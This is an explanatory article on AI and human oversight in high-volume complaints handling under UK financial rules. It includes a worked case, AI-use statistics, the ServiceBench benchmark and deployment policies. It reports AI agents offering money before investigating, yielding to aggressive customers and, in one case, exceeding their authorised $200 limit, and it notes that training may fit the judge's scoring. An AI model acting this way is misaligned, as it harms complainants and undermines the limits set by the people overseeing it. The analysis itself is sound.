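# Human oversight of AI in complaints handling: keeping automated responses to high-volume claims reviewable and accountable

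## How complaints are handled at volume, and where AI comes in

Complaints handling means receiving, investigating and answering expressions of dissatisfaction from customers, clients and members of the public. Banks, insurers, law firms, councils and universities all do it, and the largest organisations deal with thousands of complaints a month. Some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write replies, look for causes that many complaints share, and flag the cases of people who may be at risk. Human oversight means that people check what the system produces, take over the cases it should not settle, and answer for the result. In regulated sectors, rules already set much of what a proper answer must contain, whether a person or a machine writes it.

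### What counts as a complaint

A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction to which the person expects a response. It is also a claim when it asks for money or another remedy under a rule or contract. An angry one-star review is not a complaint if its author expects no reply. "What is this £25 on my statement?" is a question, "You should not have charged me £25" is a complaint, and adding "refund it, because my loan agreement does not allow it" makes the complaint a claim. Insurers use "claim" more loosely. A policyholder who reports a burst pipe and asks for payment is making a claim, even though she has no dispute with anyone yet. Her complaint begins if the insurer delays or refuses payment.

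The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates UK financial firms. Under its rulebook chapter *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly*, those firms should accept complaints free of charge and by any reasonable means. A chat message can therefore start the same deadlines as a signed letter. If an automated system files that message as a general question, the deadlines run without anyone at the firm knowing.

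### One case from receipt to ombudsman

In this invented example, a UK bank receives 20,000 complaints a month. On Monday 8 June 2026, a customer, Ms Hale, emails to complain about a £25 late fee on her loan and ask for the money back. She had told the bank in good time to move a payment from her current account to the loan, but the transfer went through two days late and the bank then charged the fee.

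The bank must first send the complainant a prompt written acknowledgement, reassuring her that it has received her complaint and is dealing with it. Under the wording in force since 1 June 2026, the acknowledgement must also state when she will get a full answer. The bank must then keep her informed of progress.

The bank then sorts the complaints. The FCA prescribes no method for this, but a person or system has to apply the distinctions in its rules. If another firm may be responsible, the bank can forward the complaint, provided it tells the customer why. If the complaint has come too late for the ombudsman, the bank may reject it without considering the merits, but must again explain why. Complaints about payment services and electronic money have shorter deadlines than the rest. Ms Hale's email is harder to sort because it complains about both a late transfer, which concerns a payment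 service, and a fee, which concerns a loan. The shorter deadlines bind the bank on the transfer, and it may choose to apply them to the whole complaint.

| Step | Limit in DISP 1 | Ms Hale's case |
|---|---|---|
| Written acknowledgement | Promptly | No fixed day |
| Quick resolution, which she must accept | Close of the third business day after receipt | Thursday 11 June |
| Final response on the transfer | 15 business days | Monday 29 June |
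| Final response on the transfer, in exceptional circumstances and after a holding response | 35 business days | Monday 27 July |
| Final response on the fee, or a written explanation of the delay | Eight weeks | Monday 3 August |

These limits are from the FCA's 1 June 2026 update; the rulebook lists a further version dated 15 July 2026. Investment complaints follow a parallel set of rules, and complaints about motor finance commission have modified limits.

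Investigation is the centre of the process. The bank must investigate "competently, diligently and impartially", and must obtain more information where it needs it. It then has to assess, fairly, consistently and promptly, what the complaint is about, whether to uphold it, what remedy fits, and whether another firm shares the blame. Relevant factors include all the evidence, similar complaints, regulators' guidance and the ombudsman's decisions in comparable cases. The bank must explain its decision in a way that is fair, clear and not misleading, and must promptly pay whatever it offers and the customer accepts. For Ms Hale this means that somebody has to find out when she gave the instruction and why the transfer was late. A courteous reply that quotes the late-fee policy correctly, and never touches the transfer log, would fail the duty. (The bank must also look for causes common to many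 complaints and keep a record of each one.)

In its final response, the bank can accept the complaint, offer a remedy without accepting it, or reject it with reasons. In every case, it must tell Ms Hale that she may now go to the ombudsman. If the bank cannot send a final response within eight weeks, it must explain why, say when it expects to send one, and give her the same information about the ombudsman. The FCA expects firms to have addressed the substance of almost all complaints by then.

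When a firm resolves a complaint by the close of the third business day after receipt, the time-limit rules no longer apply and a shorter written notice replaces the final response. Automation makes this faster route attractive. But the duty to investigate and assess fairly still applies in full, and a complaint counts as resolved only when the complainant has indicated that she accepts the response. If the bank's system refunds Ms Hale within the hour and she writes back "thank you", the bank can use the faster route, but it cannot treat silence as agreement, however quickly it replied.

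If Ms Hale is still dissatisfied, she can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. An investigator gives an initial assessment, which either side can contest by asking an ombudsman for a final decision. The bank must cooperate and comply promptly with any award.

### Why more complaints are arriving

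The Legal Ombudsman (LeO), which does the same job for complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, up 37% from 10,447 the year before. It accepted 8,412 for some kind of resolution, up 16%, and resolved 8,199, slightly fewer than the previous year. Part of the gap between complaints received and accepted is due to complaints still awaiting assessment.

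The Financial Ombudsman Service is under similar pressure. It expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it had budgeted for, and has budgeted for 273,100 in 2027-28, according to its budget consultation, as reported in LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026).

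All three bodies count only the disputes that firms failed to settle, so their figures are an imperfect guide to what firms receive. The figures also have several causes. The Property Ombudsman points to housing reform and greater awareness of rights, and the Financial Ombudsman Service points to the cost of living. At the Legal Ombudsman, residential conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes, accounted for 886 of the 1,209 additional complaints accepted, and the most common grievances in that area are delay and poor communication. A quarter of the people who came to the Legal Ombudsman said their lawyer had never sent a final response. Some of its workload therefore consists of complaints that nobody answered, which is the best argument for letting software help with replies.

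Both also cite complainants' use of AI. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* describes how free tools have made formal, legalistic letters almost effortless to produce. Court fees still act as a filter, ranging from £35 for the smallest claims to £10,000 for those above £200,000. Complaints to banks have no such filter because the rules require them to be free.

### How much of it AI writes

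The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), in its evidence to a review for the FCA, estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. This covers only the replies people send after an investigator has given a first view, and many of those who reply presumably disagree and have an argument to build. The service describes the work behind the estimate as "early small sample analysis" and gives no sample size or method, so nobody can calculate its margin of error. The estimate has since circulated in a broader form. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports the service's chief operating officer as saying that AI had generated or heavily assisted up to a third of a sample of recent complaints. If both statements rest on the same sample, the narrower one is safer to use.

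The Legal Ombudsman went further in its October 2026 research, *AI and complaints: removing barriers, reinforcing divides?* Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports for the news site Legal Futures that staff reviewed 100 complaint files picked at random and another 100 about residential conveyancing, and found signs of AI in 51% of files. Rose's account does not make clear whether the 51% refers to one set or both. For the 100 random files alone, the margin of sampling error is about ten percentage points either way. For all 200 it is about seven, but the combined sample heavily over-represents conveyancing, which makes up only 36% of the cases the ombudsman accepts.

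Detection is the larger problem. The reviewers looked for signs such as heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and the lack of a clear or practical request. But a careful person can use AI without leaving any of these signs, and an angry person can produce all of them without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewers caught 80% of the files written with AI help and wrongly marked 10% of the others. A count of 51% would then mean a true share of about 59%. If they caught 95% but wrongly marked 30% of the others, the same count would mean about 32%. Without known error rates, the figure shows little more than that AI use is common in these files. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), which cites the 51%, adds that detection tools are unreliable and that most complaints of this kind are AI-assisted, meaning that a person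 supplied the grievance and the tool arranged the facts and the wording.

Surveys avoid the detection problem by asking people directly, but they depend on accurate answers. In an Ipsos survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of that group had used an AI tool to help. The 54% measures something different from the 51%, since it includes people who only considered complaining and covers services far outside the law. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that one in six people with a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft complaints. The longer period may explain some of the difference, because it includes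 a time when fewer people used these tools.

In the Ipsos survey, 47% of people who used AI to help them decide whether to complain said it had influenced them not to, and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. On these answers, chatbots deter more complaints than they prompt, contrary to the usual account. It is unknown whether the complaints they deter are the ones without merit, and the ombudsman says it has no insight into what guidance people received.

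There is stronger evidence that AI makes complaints longer and more tangled than that it makes them more numerous. The claim about numbers rests mainly on the judgement of the bodies that receive complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service has seen professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award, respond to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200 pages that contain several errors. Caseworkers then have to check the laws and past decisions cited, some of which do not exist. Financial firms report receiving the same kind of complaint, though the service understands that this is not yet causing them significant operational trouble.

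None of this entitles an organisation to dismiss such complaints. A complaint written with AI is still a complaint, as National Law Review puts it, and some people could not complain without the tool. Three-quarters of the AI users in the Ipsos survey said it had helped them understand the process and feel more confident, and Rose reports evidence that it helps with translation and improves access for neurodivergent people. The Legal Ombudsman's guidance note for law firms, *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026), also calls the tools a force for good when people use them well.

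How to respond is more contested. Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm, warns universities against "fighting fire with fire", meaning answering AI-written complaints with AI-written decisions, but gives no data to support this advice. The ombudsmen are moving some way in the other direction. Legal Ombudsman's *An update on LeO’s digital transformation strategy* (2026), a board paper, reports automated triage of incoming cases and early use of an AI tool that helps staff write decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service is adopting AI to help its staff identify the central issues in a case sooner, while decisions "remain human".

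### Four kinds of software

"AI" in a complaints department can mean several quite different programs, and they fail in different ways.

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed list of categories. Its makers train it on complaints that people have already labelled, and it learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. Given Ms Hale's email, it might return a score of 0.82 for "fees and charges", 0.11 for "payment not made" and small scores for everything else. The highest score is for the fee, although the transfer is what went wrong. The firm's software then sends the email to the queue with the highest score, or to a person if no score is high enough. A classifier cannot choose a category outside its list. Sentiment analysis, which estimates how angry or distressed a writer sounds, usually uses a classifier too. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that financial firms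 increasingly use AI to route complaints and gauge their tone, and warns that rigid systems could filter out complex or unusual forms of vulnerability.

Developers train a large language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. It writes its reply to Ms Hale one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what came before. This makes it fluent on almost any subject, but a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one because the model produces likely text and has no built-in step that checks it against the facts. These false statements, called hallucinations, are the source of the imaginary laws in consumers' letters, and a firm's own model can produce them too.

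Retrieval is a partial remedy. Before the model drafts a reply, a search program looks through a store of approved documents, finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input with the complaint. The input then includes the bank's actual fee policy. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* describes a public service that uses documents in this way. Its assistant searches the ombudsman's website and other sources to answer questions about how to complain and what the ombudsman can look at, while staff still make every decision on complaints. Retrieval fails when the store holds last year's policy, or when the search returns a correct passage that answers the wrong question, as the fee policy does in Ms Hale's case.

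An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take actions, such as looking up an account, requesting a document, issuing a refund or closing a case. It uses the result of each step to choose the next. An agent could open the transfer log, find the two-day delay, return the £25 and write to Ms Hale to say so. It could also return the money to the wrong account. An error in a draft does no harm until somebody sends it, but an agent may already have moved money by mistake before anyone checks.

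### Five roles for the person

The more of the work such systems do, the more the job changes for the handler, the member of staff who deals with a complaint or approves a reply that AI has drafted. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) arranges the possibilities along what he calls an autonomy spectrum, which has five points, each with a name for the role. The tasks in the right-hand column are invented.

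| Role | Who does what | A complaints task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the work and uses AI as a tool | A handler has a model shorten a 40-page complaint, then investigates and writes the reply herself |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | The system assembles a timeline from bank records while the handler phones the customer to fill the gaps |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends; the person decides | The system sets out a refund, a refund with compensation, and a refusal, and recommends one; the handler chooses |
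| Approver | AI prepares an action; the person authorises it | The system writes the reply and readies the refund; the handler approves, changes or rejects both |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within agreed limits; the person monitors outcomes | The system refunds small fees and sends the replies by itself; a manager studies the weekly figures |

"Consultant" is a slightly confusing label, since in that row the AI gives the advice. It is also the row that can most easily become like the one next to it in practice. The same model might run behind two different screens, but a handler who sees three options side by side has to think about which is right, while one who sees a single finished letter and an "approve" button can complete the task without forming her own view.

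The roles apply to individual tasks, so one bank can use several at once, with an observer overseeing routine acknowledgements and an operator handling a bereavement case. Mills does not expect every use to move through the whole spectrum, and doubts that full autonomy would be compatible with current regulation or acceptable to the public. He finds that retail finance firms have so far mostly kept people in the loop but are already piloting more autonomous uses. As the AI becomes more autonomous, questions about its accuracy give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress.

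The invented bank already answers 12,000 of its 20,000 monthly complaints with an automated reply, a message that goes to the complainant without any person approving it. For the other 8,000, the system writes an AI draft, which a handler must approve before the bank sends it. In a month of 21 working days, that is about 950 complaints and 380 drafts to approve each day. In Mills's terms, the bank's staff are observers for 60% of complaints and approvers for 40%.

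Which group Ms Hale falls into depends on how the system classifies her email. If it detects the late transfer, her case goes to a handler with a draft attached. If it detects only a £25 fee, she may get a fluent and accurate account of the bank's late-fee policy within a minute, before anyone has opened the transfer log.

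## First responses: acknowledging, informing, offering and refusing

A first response is the first substantive message a complainant receives. Ms Hale's might be an explanation of the late-fee policy, received within a minute. It would contain no decision, but she could easily mistake it for one and give up, so it makes sense to sort first responses by how they affect the complainant's position, whatever the organisation calls them.

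| Kind | Effect on the complainant | What Ms Hale might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Nothing has changed and she waits | "We have your complaint and will reply by 29 June." |
| Information | She learns something relevant and knows that her complaint is still open | "Your transfer went through two days late. We are finding out why." |
| Offer | She must choose whether to accept something in settlement | "We will refund the £25 if that settles your complaint." |
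| Refusal | She gets nothing more unless she takes the matter further | "We charged the fee correctly and will not refund it." |

One message can do several of these things, and it then counts as whichever does most to end the complaint. If the bank thanks Ms Hale, explains the policy and turns down her claim in one letter, that letter is a refusal. If it offers her £10 of the £25 she claimed, it is also refusing the other £15 and must give her reasons for doing so.

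A bank that labels a rejection as "information" will probably leave out the reasons and the ombudsman notice that the rules require.

### Replies that are hard to place

Suppose the bank writes to Ms Hale that late fees apply when a payment arrives after the due date, that hers arrived two days late, and that it hopes this helps. Every sentence is true, and none explicitly refuses her claim. But a customer with a valid claim could read this and drop it. For her, the message is in effect a refusal, made without an investigation or any mention of the ombudsman.

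A better way to identify such messages is to ask whether a reader with a good claim would know that the organisation has yet to decide, and what it will do next if she does nothing. Counting the people who stop writing will not work, because people also stop when their question has been answered, for example when they learn that a missing payment will arrive tomorrow. Adding one sentence is often enough to fix a message that fails the test.

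That sentence can matter a great deal where complainants must take each further step themselves. At the BBC, a viewer unhappy with the reply at stage 1a has to ask again at stage 1b, and then go to the Executive Complaints Unit at stage 2 (Ofcom, 2017). Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, will normally not consider the complaint until the viewer has complained to the BBC first. A viewer who thinks the first reply is final will not reach the later stages or Ofcom.

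A quick, small offer is a different problem. If the bank offers £10 "as a gesture of goodwill" within the hour and Ms Hale accepts, her consent is real but uninformed, because neither she nor the bank yet knows that the bank caused the delay. The message is still an offer, but the bank sent it too early. If the bank had offered the full £25 just as quickly, she would have got everything she asked for, but perhaps not everything she was owed. For example, the bank might also have reported the payment as late to a credit reference agency.

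An automated apology such as "We are sorry for the trouble" is part of an acknowledgement and changes nothing about the complaint. But "We are sorry we charged this fee by mistake" admits fault, and a customer would reasonably expect a refund. In *Apologetic Intelligence*, Sampson doubts that software can be sincere, and adds that public bodies' apologies are already so formulaic that they sound as if a robot had issued them. He writes that people who want an apology hope for genuine remorse, but also want explanation, action and assurance. Software can help with the last three if the facts behind them are right. The main concern is an apology that includes a false statement, such as "we have looked carefully into what happened" when nobody has opened the transfer log.

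### From complaint to sent reply

An AI draft goes through roughly the same steps in most systems, and a different error can enter at each one.

The system first reads the complaint and reduces it to something it can act on, usually a category and a summary. The typical error at this stage is omission. If the summary of Ms Hale's email keeps only the fee, the reply will be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

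Next the system retrieves policy, and it can pick a passage that doesn't fit the problem. This error is hard to spot later because the quoted policy is genuine.

It also needs account data, which requires a separate lookup. The system may open the wrong account, or open the right one and fetch too little. In Ms Hale's case, the loan account shows that a payment arrived late, but only the transfer log shows why. A fluent model given only the loan account will lack that reason but still write a reply that seems complete.

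When AI drafts a response, the familiar error is inventing a rule, a date or a phone call. A less familiar error, which can cost the organisation more, is promising a refund that no one has authorised or a reply by Friday that no one has scheduled. Organisations can end up bound by such statements, as Air Canada found when a tribunal made it pay for its chatbot's wrong advice.

Software, a handler or both then check the draft. The error at this stage is checking it against the wrong document. A checker who compares the draft with the policy will find that they agree, and can approve the reply to Ms Hale in good faith. The checker has to go back to her email to catch the omission, and needs the log to catch the gap.

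Finally, the system sends the message and updates the case, and it can get either step wrong. It may send the reply to an old address, or mark the complaint as closed when it has only been acknowledged.

Early errors are the worst to leave in because each later step tends to make them look more credible. Ms Hale's case could go wrong without the AI inventing anything, although invention gets most of the public attention.

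### ServiceBench

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built ServiceBench, a benchmark (a standard test) of how well current models handle complaints when the facts come out slowly. They believe it is the first benchmark devoted to complaints. It has 2,500 scenarios in 184 categories, drawn from airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery.

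The researchers started from public exchanges between customers and company accounts on the social network X. Because those exchanges are short, the researchers reconstructed the events that led to each complaint, the customer's experience and expectations, and the company's own record. They produced 14,373 candidate cases, filtered them for quality and picked the final set by hand.

In each test, one language model plays the customer and another plays the service agent. The customer model has the full story, which averages about 290 words, while the agent has only a summary and the company record. The customer opens with a short angry message and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. It stops when it is satisfied or when the exchange is going nowhere. The agent may apologise, refund the price, compensate a proven loss, or offer a discretionary goodwill credit of up to $200. Its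 instructions are to use the smallest remedy that fits.

A judge model then gives three scores from 1 to 5. Interactional justice is how the agent treated the customer, procedural justice is how clear and credible the process was, and distributive justice is whether the outcome fitted the failure and the harm. The averages below weight the five industries equally.

| Model | Treatment | Process | Outcome | Overall | Customer accepted | Goodwill |
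|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.54 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 89% | $41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.58 | 96% | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.10 | 89% | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 2.96 | 78% | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.53 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 2.75 | 58% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.93 | 2.54 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.87 | 2.43 | 57% | $39 |

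Every model did better on the outcome than on treatment or process. Acceptance is also a poor guide to quality. Qwen3-32B got as many customers to accept its offers as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but its overall score was half a point lower and it gave about 40% more goodwill. An organisation that counts accepted offers as resolved complaints would rate the two about equally, and might never notice that Qwen3-32B was getting acceptances by giving more goodwill.

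The most useful finding for first responses is that the three models measured for timing tended to offer goodwill before most of the customer's story had come out. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first message in 92% of conversations, and GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slower, but had made an offer by its second message in 79%. On average, between 19% and 26% of the relevant facts had come out when the first offer was made.

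In one of the published conversations, an airline customer had bought a lounge membership that turned out not to cover her trip. The agent opened with a $50 credit and raised it to $200 when she objected. It did not tell her that she had paid $399 until she asked for the price. It then offered $300, which was above its limit, and went back to $200 in the next message.

When the researchers gave the agents the whole story at the start, all three justice scores rose and the agents engaged more with the complaint. Much of the agents' weakness therefore lies in gathering the facts. Consistent with this, scores were higher where the remedy is fairly obvious, such as a mismatched product (3.50) or a disputed charge (3.32), and lowest where somebody has to investigate, as with baggage follow-up (2.50). Ms Hale's complaint looks like a disputed charge, but resolving it requires an investigation.

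The customer's manner also affected how agents responded. They tended to wait and ask little when customers were passive, and gave way too easily when customers were aggressive. In a real complaints department, this would mean better offers for aggressive customers, with no justification in written policy.

Giving the models a written procedure for handling complaints raised the overall score of all four models tested with it by 0.40 to 0.47 points; GPT-5 went from 3.45 to 3.92. Examples of past cases helped less. Giving the models both was worse than giving them the procedure alone, perhaps because they struggled to reconcile specific examples with general instructions. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own reply consistently lowered the scores. Often the first reply was reasonable and the revision was further from what the customer wanted.

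Added training had a larger effect. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,125 examples of good replies, then on 1,018 pairs in which a person had picked the better reply. Its overall score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, just above GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same cases, and its average goodwill fell from $86 to $45. All three justice scores rose, treatment and process the most, but it still trailed both larger models on outcomes. The training examples had to pass a minimum on the same three scores used to grade the model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match the judge's scoring.

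There is reason to question these results, because GPT-5 played the customer, served as the main judge and was one of the models tested. Ng and colleagues checked for the obvious problems. People with service experience rated 200 simulated conversations at 4.12 out of 5 for realism. The judge's scores correlated with those of human raters at about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each of the four AI judges they compared favoured its own family of models, though GPT-5 did so least. All four ranked GPT-5 first in that comparison, so the order of the top two models is uncertain, but the gap between strong and weak models remained.

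The remaining limits are harder to dismiss. No human agents took the test, so it is unclear whether 3.65 is better or worse than an ordinary call centre would score. The complaints are in English and mostly about large American brands, with no banks or insurers, and the AI agents could not look anything up in a live system. The seven models are also less capable than the best available in October 2026. Newer models may well ask more questions before offering money, but this needs testing, and many organisations will keep using older, cheaper models anyway.

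### When staff get suggestions from AI

The best evidence on AI responses with a human in the loop, which ServiceBench lacks, comes from technical support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines, as the company introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions, and it made none when it had too little training data for a situation.

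The company gave the tool to 1,636 agents but could train only a few at a time, so agents on the same team got access on different dates, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after with those of colleagues who did not yet have the tool, adjusting for the month, lasting differences between agents, and experience. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

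Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, a rise of 0.30 from a base of 1.97. The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes from 43. Quality stayed about the same. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

Results varied widely around the average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth were no more productive and their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may distract the best agents, or tempt them to accept its replies instead of writing their own. New agents benefited most. With two months' experience and the tool, they did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience and no tool. They also kept some of the improvement when the software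 went down, which suggests they had learned from using it.

Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Some of this was surely healthy human oversight, but the agents were in a live conversation and had to write something anyway. A handler at the invented bank, who can send a finished letter by pressing a button, may reject far fewer. The study also counts an issue as resolved without establishing whether the customer got what she was due, which matters more for a disputed fee than for a login problem.

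A more recent field experiment, on after-sales chats at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, is closer to high-volume complaints handling because agents there handle several short conversations at once under standard procedures. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved the service interaction but not the underlying resolution, and that it disrupted the work of the top agents. Together, the two studies suggest that AI drafts will make a weak complaints team faster and more courteous, but they give little reason to expect more correct decisions. They also give some reason to let the best handlers write their own replies.

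### What organisations allow

Complaint bodies disagree about which uses of AI are too risky. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, updated in April 2026, bars staff from using AI to generate text for communications outside the office, so an officer always writes the replies to complainants. But the office uses AI summaries of incoming complaints to decide which team gets a case and which cases are most urgent. As of December 2025, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, let its staff use AI to improve the clarity and style of letters and even decisions, but not to prioritise complaints or judge whether they are admissible.

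The Australian rule protects against invention and overcommitment in what the complainant reads. The European rule protects the sorting of complaints but only some of the reading, because staff may also use AI to summarise and analyse large documents attached to a complaint. If early errors are the worst to leave uncorrected, the argument for the European rule is slightly better, provided staff check those summaries against the documents and "clarity and style" means only that. A human-written letter gives limited protection if its author relied on a summary that left out the late transfer, though the Australian office says it never uses the summaries to decide what action to take. Neither office gives figures that would let an outsider compare the two approaches.

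A third approach is to let AI do more and have a named person approve the result. The Ombuds Group, a UK body that resolves disputes in rail, retail, home improvement and other sectors, adopted a system called Ctrl AI in June 2026. According to *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution* (Lagonsin, 2026), a named handler reviews and signs off any output before it goes out, and the software is fully auditable, though these are the companies' own descriptions. Naming the handler gives the complainant someone to ask and the handler a reason to read carefully. How carefully they read will depend on how many outputs they have to sign in a day and whether they can see the evidence or only the draft.

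Less is known about the BBC than about the other cases. In 2025 it gave Serco, an outsourcing company, a contract to run its audience services, including the first stage of complaints. Sampson writes that the BBC had announced a plan to use AI to handle viewers' complaints, and links the plan to this contract. TechMarketView's *Serco to take over BBC Audience Services contract from Capita* (2025) describes the needs behind the contract as broadly unchanged, including answering the public's queries and managing first-stage complaints. The award notice on the government's Contracts Finder site (2025) gives a start date of 16 April 2026. When Serco (2025) announced the award, it mentioned "a team of contact centre staff".

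It is not publicly clear whether AI now writes any of the BBC's replies, and viewers may have trouble finding out. In *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the BBC's refusal to release information about how it handles audience complaints. The regulator accepted that the BBC holds this information for journalistic or artistic purposes, which puts it outside freedom of information law.

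### Can low-stakes replies go out unreviewed?

The invented bank sends 12,000 automated replies a month. It would defend the practice with an argument that many organisations use, usually without spelling it out:

1. If little is at stake in a complaint, a wrong reply does little harm, and the customer can always write back.
2. Reviewing every reply takes handlers away from complaints where a mistake would cost more.
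3. The bank can tell which complaints have little at stake when it sends the reply, before anyone has investigated.
4. So it may send replies to those complaints without review.

The second premise is sound. At three minutes each, reading 12,000 replies would take 600 hours a month, or about four full-time handlers.

The first point is weaker than it looks. Each percentage point of error in those replies affects 120 people a month, and the errors will cluster. If the system retrieves the wrong policy passage for one late fee, it will probably retrieve it for all of them. A reply that reads like a refusal also stops people from writing back.

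But the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Before investigating, the bank has some useful information, including the amount claimed, the product, the customer's own words and any notes on the account. In ServiceBench, most models offered more goodwill in the more serious categories of complaint, so software can rank kinds of complaint by how bad they usually are. It lacks the facts of the particular case, though, and those same models were making offers with a quarter of the facts or less.

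The bank can see at once that Ms Hale's £25 claim, for example, is small, but it has to investigate to learn whether the late payment has damaged her credit record, whether she is already short of money, and whether the fault that delayed her transfer also delayed a thousand others. Most complaints will probably turn out to be as trivial as they seemed, but the bank would be using the size of the claim to decide whether to investigate, before it knew how serious the problem was.

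One could answer that the bank is never certain of the stakes even after investigating, and that it has to draw the line somewhere. That is true, and it means the premise needs replacing more than it needs abandoning. What the bank can know before it investigates is what its own message will do. A plain acknowledgement leaves every option open, however serious the complaint turns out to be, so sending it unreviewed is safe enough provided the complaint really does stay open and reaches whoever should see it. A refusal ends things for anyone who believes it, and a small claim does not change that. (Data protection law also has its own test for decisions taken without a person.)

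Offers fall in between. The bank can reasonably refund Ms Hale the full £25 without a handler, because that is what she asked for, so long as it does not treat her thanks as proof that nothing else went wrong. An automatic offer of £10 is harder to defend, because by accepting it she would give up £15 before anyone knows whose fault the delay was.

This rule is easiest to evade with messages labelled as information, since the system that writes a message may also label it. A message reciting the late-fee policy would always pass as information. The bank could require every unreviewed message of this kind to include a fixed sentence saying that it has not yet decided the complaint and that a named team will reply by a given date. To keep that promise, someone would have to open the transfer log. The bank would lose some of the saving from 12,000 automated replies, and it would find out how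 much of that saving had come from complaints it never looked into.

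## Pattern detection: finding what many complaints have in common

Pattern detection finds causes or trends that many complaints share, for example "late-fee complaints rose by half this week, and many of them mention a delayed transfer". Such a finding describes the group and can be true even if some of the customers simply forgot to pay, so the bank cannot uphold or reject any one complaint on that basis alone. The bank can treat the finding as evidence, because the FCA lists similar complaints among the factors for assessing a case, but somebody still has to check Ms Hale's transfer log before deciding her complaint.

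In the week of 8 June, the invented bank receives 63 complaints about late fees on loans, including hers. It normally gets about 40.

### From texts to an alarm

The software first turns each complaint into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a complaint concerns a fee, and the second measures how much it concerns a transfer. Ms Hale's email might be (0.6, 0.8). A complaint from a customer who forgot to pay and resents the fee would be (1, 0), and one from a customer whose late transfer cost him nothing would be (0, 1).

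To compare two of these vectors, the software multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results. Ms Hale's email scores 0.6 against the fee complaint and 0.8 against the transfer complaint. If the bank groups complaints that score at least 0.75, her email is grouped only with the transfer complaint. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.55, her email matches both, and some methods would then put all three in one group, although the fee and transfer complaints have nothing in common. Such groupings are hard to explain because the numbers in a real vector rarely have a meaning anyone could name.

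Clustering gathers similar vectors into groups. An older method, latent Dirichlet allocation, works from the words themselves and treats each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. Researchers have used it to track how topics change over time in the public complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to the survey of earlier work in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026).

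Next, an analyst or a language model reads some of the complaints in each group and names the group. The name may describe a subject, such as "late fees", or a cause, such as "transfers delayed by a software fault". The bank can correct only causes, but software that reads nothing but complaints will mostly find subjects, because customers know what happened to them but rarely why.

Finally, the software counts the complaints in each group every week and raises an alarm when a count is unusually high. The groups have to stay the same for the counts to be comparable, so one sensible arrangement is to run the clustering occasionally to discover new groups and have a classifier sort each week's complaints into the existing ones.

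### How many false alarms to expect

If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the weekly count (roughly its typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. For an average of 40 complaints a week, the standard deviation is about 6.3, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is 40 + 3 × 6.3, or about 59.

A count that high will sometimes occur by chance. The bell curve puts the probability of landing more than three deviations above the average at 0.135%. For counts of this kind, very high values are more likely than the bell curve predicts, and the exact calculation (using the Poisson distribution) gives 0.29% for 59 or more. The bank checks 150 categories every week, which makes 7,800 checks a year. If every category behaved like this one, it should expect about 23 false alarms a year, twice the 11 that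 the bell curve predicts.

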